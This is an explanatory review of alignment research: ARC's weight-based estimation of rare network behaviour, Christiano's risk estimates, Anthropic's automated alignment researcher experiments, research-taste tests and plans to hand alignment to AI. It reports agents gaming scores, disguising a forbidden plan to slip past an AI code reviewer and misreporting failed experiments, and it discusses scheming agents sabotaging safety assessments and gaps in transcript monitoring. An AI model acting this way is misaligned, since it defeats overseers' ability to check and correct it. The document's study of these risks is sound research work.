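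Developers could then train the network on a better objective. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error on a sample of inputs. If a dangerous event occurs once in a billion inputs, a sample of ten million has only about a 1% chance of including it, so training will probably do nothing to prevent it. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) suggests adjusting the weights to reduce the estimator's figure instead, which would include the probability of the dangerous event even if the event had never occurred. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers can't test that model in the real 2032 before they release it, but the mechanism that checks the date would already be in its weights.

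### Networks with random weights

ARC began with untrained networks, whose weights are random. Hilton compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the explanation as training changes the weights, and he expects that to be much harder.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to the results, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the network's average output when the inputs are random numbers drawn from a normal distribution.

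Their method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network, one layer at a time, rather than following individual inputs. It describes the distribution by its cumulants, a series of summary statistics. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. Simple algebra gives the effect of the weights on the cumulants. The effect of replacing negative numbers with zero is harder to calculate, so the method approximates that step with polynomials. The first-order cumulants after the last layer are the estimate. Tracking higher orders usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computing.

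If each layer has *n* neurons, the best version of the method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², compared with *n*²/ε² for sampling. Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers, small errors and a slightly modified activation function. They tested the method with the usual activation function on networks 256 neurons wide. In networks with two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's when both used the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

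The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. In one test, Wu and colleagues gave the method about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling with that many runs is useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695, but the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Wu and colleagues also used the method to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply only while the weights are random.

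Depth is a problem because the approximation errors build up from layer to layer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most

*c × (L/n)ᴷ*

Here *L* is the number of hidden layers, *K* is the highest order of cumulant tracked, and *c* depends only on *K*. For *K* = 3, increasing the number of layers from 4 to 32 at the same width would make this limit 512 times larger.

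Outsiders soon ran into the same difficulty. In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that hosts programming contests, launched a public competition to improve on ARC's results. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited entrants to estimate the average outputs of random networks by any method within a fixed computing budget. The Phase 1 networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey, also found that methods based on cumulants could not compete at that depth.

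For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. This lowered the depth-to-width ratio *L*/*n* from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks that Wu and colleagues had tested. In *Everything we tried*, the solo contestant 504aldo reported reaching about tenth place with a third-order cumulant method and listed 25 ideas that hadn't worked. So the mechanistic approach is competitive when networks are wide enough for their depth. Nobody knows whether any such method can match sampling on random networks of unlimited depth.

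### Small trained networks

Trained networks are harder to explain, even tiny ones. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. To show that they understand a network, ARC's researchers have to estimate its accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as they could by sampling inputs.

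They managed this for a network with ten parameters that picks the smaller of two numbers. It bases its choice on whether *a₀x₀ − a₁x₁* is positive, where *x₀* and *x₁* are the inputs and the two coefficients depend on which region the inputs are in. If *a₀* and *a₁* were equal, the network would always be right. In the regions where it can make a mistake, they differ by about one part in 2¹¹, so it goes wrong only when the two inputs are almost the same. Its error rate is therefore about

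*1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000*

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

A similar analysis, with shortcuts based on symmetry, more or less worked for a network with 32 parameters. The next network the researchers studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, and handles lists of ten numbers. It has far too many regions to check one by one, so they looked for calculations they could recognise. They found five neurons that together keep track of the largest number so far, and of what the largest would be if one number were missing. This is a sensible way to do the task, because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. The researchers also built a larger network by hand on this principle, and it was right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the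 trained one.

Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that the researchers could not untangle, although someone who read about those five might well feel that they understood the network. The researchers also could not turn what they knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC would consider such an estimate a major breakthrough. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger than this network.

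A commenter on Christiano's announcement reported solving the 432-parameter network and posted a summary written by Claude Fable, but the code was private. According to the summary, the accuracy calculated from the weights matched the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. Measuring accuracy that precisely by sampling would take tens of billions of random inputs, so the match suggests that both figures came from the same test inputs. The point of ARC's test is to compare the compute needed for the calculation with that needed for sampling, and the summary doesn't include this comparison.

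ARC has also experimented on language models with one to four layers. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods that examined the inside of the model estimated rare events better than plain sampling did. Sampling that concentrates on inputs likely to produce the event did better still.

The biggest gap is in finding structure. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended a series of essays by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher. The first essay is about the difficulty of finding explanations. A year later, *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledged that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and said that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

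ARC also has to deal with real data. Analyzing a chatbot's weights can't show how often people ask it for help with homework, so developers have to measure that from samples. ARC is comfortable using samples here because nothing has shaped users' questions to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the network to do so. ARC has done little concrete work on how to handle real data.

### Christiano's estimates

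Christiano estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. His main concern is that penalising bad behaviour may teach an AI to avoid getting caught. If the AI behaves perfectly in every test, developers cannot tell from its behaviour whether they have fixed the problem.

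He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan for that situation. It depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, pointing out that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they have found in a computation. The second is that finding the explanation of a trained network is not much harder than training it. He gives this less than even odds.

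He thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. To do so, ARC would need to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, extend the method to real-world data, and answer questions that sampling can't. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%.

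If success eliminated the entire risk, and was impossible without ARC's work in those years, a 10% chance of success would be worth

*10% × 20 percentage points = 2 percentage points*

Christiano's figure of 0.4 points is a fifth of that. He gives two reasons for a lower figure but doesn't quantify either. Success would cut the risk by a lot but not to zero, and it might come later even if ARC did nothing now. For example, if success removed 60% of the risk, and a third of the chance of success depended on ARC's present work, the benefit would be 2 × 0.6 × ⅓ = 0.4 points. His figure also includes some smaller benefits, so his discounts on the main one must be a little steeper than in this example.

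A reduction of 0.4 points means one chance in 250 of preventing a takeover, which would be an extraordinary achievement for a small organisation. But the figure depends heavily on the 10%, which is Christiano's judgement of his own project, and ARC's results so far give outsiders little basis for checking it. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

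One commenter thought the estimate for existing methods was far too optimistic. The commenter argued that most alignment work consists of adding training exercises vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that companies' models had been involved in hacking incidents at similar rates despite very different investments in alignment. Christiano replied that he counts such exercises as existing methods, and that developers could push them much harder. He acknowledged that this is one of the main arguments against working at ARC. If existing methods could work but companies are likely to apply them badly, a researcher might do more good by helping to apply them well. If the commenter is right, a breakdown is more likely than Christiano thinks, so a backup plan is more necessary.

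### The case for preparing now

ARC may not have much time. In a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling it. Patel summarises his view as a hope that AI systems will find a solution along the way. This raises the question of why anyone should work on a difficult theory now, when AI systems may soon be much better researchers.

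Christiano expects that if existing methods fail, people will be able to delay dangerous AI by months or years but not decades, though he thinks even a four-year delay is less likely than not. He expects people to spend much of the last few months or years before superhuman AI responding to emergencies, so few will have attention left for an ambitious new theory. AI will speed up many kinds of work, but its conceptual research may still be "slop" that looks good in the short term.

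Even very capable AI systems could not do everything at once, because some steps depend on the results of others. People would then have very little time to understand an unfamiliar solution well enough to rely on it. Christiano accepts that future AI will help a great deal, but he doesn't think it will make preparation irrelevant.

Christiano doubts that researchers would learn anything important from seeing how current methods fail, which might otherwise be a reason to wait. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in connection with an evaluation. Christiano thinks an AI could go from trying to hack a company for reward to trying to take over a government just by becoming more capable, without any conceptually new behaviour. He also believes that an essay he wrote in 2016 describes the AI of 2026 well, and he expects the remaining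 changes before superhuman AI to be even smaller than those since then. If he is right, a theory designed for today's networks should still apply.

This argument assumes that AI will be dangerous before it is good at developing new concepts. Wentworth's experience supports that assumption, since he found models almost useless for novel theory even as they became able to prove theorems. If AI became good at conceptual work first, it might repeat years of ARC's research in a few weeks. Even then, ARC's work could save time, because the AI would start with precise conjectures and test problems, and a few people would already know enough to judge its answers.

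### ARC's plan to automate itself

Christiano wants AI to do some of this work. ARC's staff already use AI extensively, and his announcement advertises for an "automation lead". This engineer would build better tools, make ARC's use of AI more systematic, and get access to models and computing power, so that ARC automates its work as quickly as possible.

ARC can make better use of AI than it could a few years ago because the matching sampling principle gives it problems whose solutions can be scored. Previously, its researchers had no clear standard for deciding whether an estimate was good enough. Now an AI can write an estimator, a computer can measure its error and how much compute it uses, and the AI can try again. ARC set up the public competition partly to find out how far language models could get this way.

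The competition also showed how people, or AI, can go in the wrong direction when they pursue a score. ARC hoped for replacements for sampling, but the leading entrants in Phase 1 mostly improved sampling itself. The rules allowed this, and ARC had to change the networks to make its own approach more competitive. Entrants could also cheat the software that counted their calculations, for instance by changing numbers in its memory. In Phase 2, the organisers banned all computation outside that software.

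People don't necessarily learn much from a high score, either. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all without a published explanation. To encourage useful ideas, AIcrowd planned a separate $20,000 prize for the entry that most advances ARC's research. The decision would take into account a written explanation of the method as well as the score.

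Designing estimators for new types of network is probably the easiest work for the automation lead to hand over. Many AI agents could do this in parallel, just as ARC hopes to divide it among academics in different fields. Attempts to find the structure in a trained network could also be scored, as AlgZoo shows, but ARC doesn't yet know what form an explanation should take. An AI that improved the score on one small network might not discover anything that applied to the next. There is no comparable score for deciding which behaviour to reward.

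### What an explanation leaves open

Several people who replied to Christiano doubted that explaining a network would be enough to align it. One asked whether a deceptive AI might learn to fool the estimator, just as it might learn to fool ordinary tests. Christiano replied that ordinary training can't distinguish two networks that behave identically in training, even if they would behave differently elsewhere. An estimator that detected how a network was thinking could penalise the one that would behave badly later. ARC would still have to show that its method worked on a network that was trying to get a good score. Christiano's answer is reasonable in principle, but nobody has yet built an estimator of this kind for a trained network of any size, let alone a deceptive one.

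Others raised practical problems. An explanation of fixed weights might stop applying if an AI kept learning after its release, or if the danger came from many AI systems interacting over a long time. If ARC did find compact explanations of how AI solves difficult problems, developers might also use them to build more powerful systems.

The most fundamental objection was that a network's weights do not determine what counts as aligned. A commenter gave the example of an AI that follows an instruction literally, which could be helpful, negligent or manipulative depending on what the person meant and the circumstances. The network's calculations could be the same in each case, so you could not tell which it was even from a complete explanation of them. The commenter accepted that ARC's methods might give strong assurance about narrower questions, such as whether an AI had accessed forbidden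 data or taken an irreversible action without permission.

Christiano partly answers this in his replies to other people. He says people would ask ARC's system for the probability of something they can define, and he does not expect it ever to report that a model is "trying" to do something. For example, if a chess program deliberately played badly in certain positions, its estimated chance of winning from those positions would fall. For a more powerful AI, people could ask how likely an investigation of its actions would be to find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply if the AI begins an attempt to take over.

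This lets people use their own judgement without first writing down a definition of alignment. It fails if the AI takes over in a way that no investigation would uncover. To handle that case, ARC would need to specify the real cause of what people observe, such as an actual diamond rather than a convincing picture of one. Christiano has some ideas for doing this but describes them as far from complete.

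*A Mike's-Eye View* says the most neglected part of ARC's programme is the question of what to align an AI to. It favours an AI that keeps its user safe and leaves difficult questions for the user to judge later. ARC would then have to distinguish an AI that makes the world better from one that merely persuades the user that it does. Productive work on this requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of other alignment research, and few people currently have both.

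## Automated alignment researchers

ARC is still looking for someone to automate its research, but researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program have already let AI agents run alignment projects. These agents, which they call automated alignment researchers, propose experiments, run them, interpret the outcomes and decide what to try next, with little human help. The two projects, published in April and August 2026, were about training methods and involved almost no theory. They are still relevant to theory-heavy moonshots because the agents had to choose which ideas to pursue as well as carry them out.

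### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes, concerned weak-to-strong supervision. If AI becomes much more capable than people, they will have to train it using judgements that are worse than its own. Researchers imitate this situation by having a small, weak model train a stronger one. They then measure how much of the stronger model's potential survives the teacher's mistakes, using a quantity called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

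*PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)*

The best possible score is what the student would achieve after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student could reach 80%. If the student reaches 65% after learning from the teacher, the PGR is (65 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

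Two human researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had a place to run code, a forum for sharing results with the others, and access to a server that returned the PGR of any method it submitted. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached 0.97. In the example above, the human method would bring the student to 64.6% and the agents' method to 79.4%. The run cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

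The agents had more time than the humans. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. But cheap labour is part of what AI offers, and Anthropic suggests that trying a huge number of ideas may make up for poor judgement about which ones are promising. The agents did better when each was given a different, deliberately vague hint about where to start. Without the hints, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Making them follow a fixed sequence of steps hurt their results badly, because when left alone they tested ideas in small experiments before committing to larger ones.

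Some agents tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Another had to predict whether pieces of code were right, and found it could run them against tests and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these tricks, which show nothing about learning from a weak teacher.

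The agents had developed their methods on chat tasks. On new tasks, their best method scored 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, while their second-best scored 0.75 in maths and made coding worse. Anthropic also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. This test covered only one method and scored it simply, so it is weak evidence about what agents could achieve at that scale. Still, Anthropic concluded that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work with.

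This matters more than usual for weak-to-strong supervision. The server needed the correct answers to calculate PGR, so the agents could choose between methods by seeing which came closest to those answers. People supervising an AI smarter than themselves wouldn't have such answers, so they would have to develop a method on questions they could check and then rely on it for questions they couldn't.

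### Ten known alignment failures

The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used ten problems with established tests, including deception, power seeking, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, to behave better. They worked for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried could use about half an hour of training on one graphics processor.

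The agents' score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For example, the benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request, disguised the requests in three different ways. On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured the fraction of the distance from the model's original score to a perfect score that a method closed. They then combined the fractions using a geometric mean, which heavily penalises a method that neglects any benchmark. If a method closes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.004 of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is about 0.33, but the geometric mean is

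*(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.004)^(1/3) = 0.1*

The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark for each failure was completely hidden from them. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The gains also held in models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the audits where another AI invented new scenarios and tried to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their methods didn't generalise.

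The blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that making the models' behaviour safer also lowered their scores for following precise instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The experiment rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

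Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea improved the score while preserving the model's abilities.

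Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which must have benefited from luck. The experiment shows that an agent can beat an expert when only the agent can test its ideas, which is useful to know because the agent costs $4 an hour and the expert $150.

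More surprisingly, agents given a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. There were 30 runs of each kind, and agents given an idea could abandon it if they found something clearly better. All the agents had read the same survey of the literature, so the result doesn't mean that human ideas in general are useless to them. It suggests that the starting point matters little when an agent can test an idea in half an hour. The starting point may matter more in agent theory, where a bad definition can mislead people for years before anyone notices.

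The agents also relied heavily on existing work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach from the literature, and for power seeking, 95% used a standard family of training methods. In a separate run without the literature survey, the agents closed 21% of the distance on sycophancy, compared with 29% with the survey. This compares only one run of each kind, but it suggests that agents would find a field with a small literature harder.

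Two further agents, which had to discard any idea that an AI judge considered too familiar, produced more novel methods. The judge rated their winning methods considerably more novel than the human ideas. These methods did at least as well as the others on the benchmarks. In the audits, the method for power seeking did much better and the method for sycophancy did worse.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score through random variation. Other agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format, or tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed their code. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as the best.

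Finally, they tried a setup closer to real AI development, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some alignment training but not most of it. Using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 produced a model that scored 65% in an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is much better than April's result at production scale. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

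### Measures of research judgement

In both experiments, people chose the problem and a computer scored the attempts. Researchers also need judgement, or "taste", to decide which problems are worth solving, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions separately from programming skill. The model under test could only describe experiments in words and read the reports, while a fixed coding agent did everything else.

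Jaffe and Sherburn's eight tasks resemble work at AI companies, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They recruited 24 experts to attempt the tasks with the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best result became the standard. A model counted as twice as efficient if it took 20 hours to reach a score that the expert needed all 40 hours to reach. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

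This efficiency, meaning how quickly models reach a good solution, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

Models have done less well in tests of ordinary research work. The research group Epoch AI had six models attempt tasks its own staff do, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

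In an earlier round of the same test, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do.

These results are compatible with TasteVal's because the two tests reward different things. In TasteVal, a model that designs an experiment badly usually gets a poor score and can try again. At Epoch, Astra had no score from which it could tell that its pilot was broken. TasteVal also gives the model its problem, so a model can do well without choosing one.

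Both tests show some of the same weaknesses. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether its result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human submissions contained none either, so relying on existing ideas was no handicap on these tasks, but it would be a serious one in a programme that needs new theory.

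Another August experiment, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the 28 researchers' ideas. It gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit to answer each one. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

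The agents did all the engineering and proposed directions much like Kirgis and colleagues' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their credit unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the team later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of these mistakes on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach, but they consider the papers poor enough that this would not have changed their verdict.

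### Whether the gap is widening

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They cite the two rejected papers as early evidence that AI can't yet do open-ended research. Those papers show a large gap in the summer of 2026, but a single test can't show whether the gap is growing.

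One part of TasteVal does compare models of different ages. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed. The table gives each model's efficiency relative to the best expert, who could see the scores.

| Model | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score roughly halved the efficiency of both models. The newer model was eight times as efficient as the older one with the score visible and more than nine times as efficient with it hidden, so the proportional loss from hiding the score was no larger for the newer model, though the numbers are uncertain with only four tasks. The newer model was better at making its own tests. It often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain, whereas the older one mostly set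 aside part of its training data, which was often a poor guide to the hidden test.

Epoch's results also suggest some improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the grading criteria in October, and Fable 5.2 met 82% in November. OpenAI's model stayed at 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

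Models have improved less at judging which alignment research to do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and most models did little better than chance. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%. A commenter on the paper pointed out that the researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, which the models could not do.

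AI seems to be getting better at running research without a visible score, but there is little evidence yet that it can decide which research is worth doing. Theory-heavy programmes depend on that decision more than most, as Wentworth and Lorell's experience with natural latents suggests.

### How to score a definition

The success of both Anthropic experiments depended on having something to measure. If researchers could score new definitions in agent theory, they could use AI agents to search for good ones in much the same way. Nobody has a correct definition of "goal" to compare the candidates with, so researchers can't use a score like PGR and would need an indirect test.

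One option is to state in advance what the definition must achieve. Natural latents are an example, because their two conditions are exactly what it takes to guarantee that Alice can recover her latent from Bob's. An AI could propose thousands of definitions and try to prove in Lean that each meets such a requirement. People would have to choose the requirements carefully, because if they required only that every system have exactly one goal, a definition that gave a thermostat and a chess program the same goal would pass.

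Researchers could also score a definition by how well it predicts behaviour. They might train hundreds of small networks to pursue different goals, then ask an AI to use its definition to infer each network's goal from its weights and predict what the network would do in a new environment. This would rule out the empty definition that a system's goal is to do whatever it does, which fits any past behaviour but predicts nothing. As in the second Anthropic experiment, they could keep some networks and environments hidden to discourage cheating.

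However, a network may not have learned the goal its trainers intended, so the answer key could be wrong. Predictions about behaviour would be a safer test, because researchers can run the network and check them. Researchers still couldn't test the most important thing, whether the definition works for an AI far more capable than any that exists. The method that worked on small models in April made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4, which is a reason to be careful about assuming that the definition would work for a far more capable AI.

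A third possibility is to rely on expert opinion, as Baig and colleagues did. Their researchers initially agreed about pairs of proposals only 53% of the time. Discussing the pairs and dropping judgements that people weren't confident about raised agreement to 68%, and keeping only pairs with a large difference in score raised it to 77%. The remaining pairs are the clear cases, but a new definition is most likely to need judging when experts disagree about it. Agent theory also has few experts to ask. If they all share a mistaken view, work that repeats the mistake will score well, and this is one way automated research could mislead the people who rely on it.

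An AI could probably exploit any one of these tests, but a geometric mean of several would be harder to exploit because a definition would have to do reasonably well on all of them. For now, people would probably have to design the tests. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five complete papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty and generality as low, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at formulating questions that matter.

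## The plan to hand alignment research over to AI

AI agents are still poor at choosing research questions, but people could wait for agents that are good at it and then give them the whole problem, including the definitions. OpenAI is openly working towards this. The plan is tempting for supporters of a theory-heavy moonshot because they can answer any gap in the mathematics by saying that a future AI will fill it.

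People want a theory of AI systems so that they can tell whether a powerful AI is safe. The objection to having an AI write that theory is that telling whether the theory is right may be just as difficult. A handover plan only defers the problem unless people would be able to check whether the AI had solved it.

### How the handover would work

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe the plan as a chain of agents. Developers begin with Agent 0, an AI that can do experimental alignment research, and confirm that it is not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on how to align a slightly more capable model, Agent 1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent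 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

At first, people choose what to study and decide what the results mean, while agents write code and run experiments. Later, agents invent methods, propose new measures of alignment and write the safety assessments. People then act much like research funders, reading reports and deciding what to fund.

The plan is attractive because no agent has to align anything much smarter than itself. But it needs many steps, and the risks add up. If each of ten handovers carried a separate 2% risk that developers would accept a scheming model, the risk of accepting at least one would be

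*1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%*

A scheming agent that got through could then sabotage the assessments of its successors.

In 2022 Jan Leike wrote about building a "minimum viable product" for alignment. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* uses the term for an AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. In July 2023 OpenAI put Leike and Ilya Sutskever in charge of a new Superalignment team. According to *24* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview with Leike, the team had four years to build a trustworthy, human-level automated alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

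OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, but kept the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company had an automated "research intern". It can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expects that a full automated researcher could work on alignment too, and hopes to have one by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's deadline for solving the whole problem.

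### What companies have already handed over

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides the process into doing research, reviewing it and making decisions. Companies have gone furthest in handing over the research itself. In November, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agent work for every day of human work, up from 3.1 in August. At Anthropic, Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request, while people supervised it and approved the result.

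People now review very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, people read at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how reliably these human reviewers catch problems.

People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model, but there is some evidence that AI is improving at smaller ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where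 the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. OpenAI has admitted that it does not yet know how to reach that stage safely (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic lists how alignment would work then among the things it is least certain about. Models might discover solutions that people have missed, or the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound as each model builds the next.

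### How errors could get past reviewers

The plan could fail because an early agent is scheming and sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. Bowkis and colleagues set these possibilities aside. They argue that agents that aren't scheming could still produce research that looks convincing but contains a serious error, and that this research could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model.

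Developers have to judge a new model's safety from indirect tests, and people probably make systematic mistakes about how much these tests show. Agents that learn from human judgement will learn the same mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to approve them. Human researchers working without AI would also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI's mistakes are likely to be harder to find.

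The most important problem is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in a typical paper and reviewers notice eight of them. Training gradually removes those eight. The papers get better, but they still contain two mistakes, and reviewers now find nothing wrong with them.

AI also makes mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model taking the test could read the name and behave well. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so an agent might reveal that something is a test in a way that no human reviewer would notice.

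Agents with the same training are likely to share blind spots, so a check by ten copies is much less reassuring than a check by ten independent experts. Reviewers who receive hundreds of papers a week will probably read them quickly, and the thousands of results cited in a safety assessment may be connected in ways nobody has noticed. A solution for superintelligence might also depend on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow.

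These problems would get worse once agents began designing their own measures of alignment. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, people chose the score and the agents tried to raise it. If an agent had designed a subtly flawed score, every later project that used it would have inherited the flaw.

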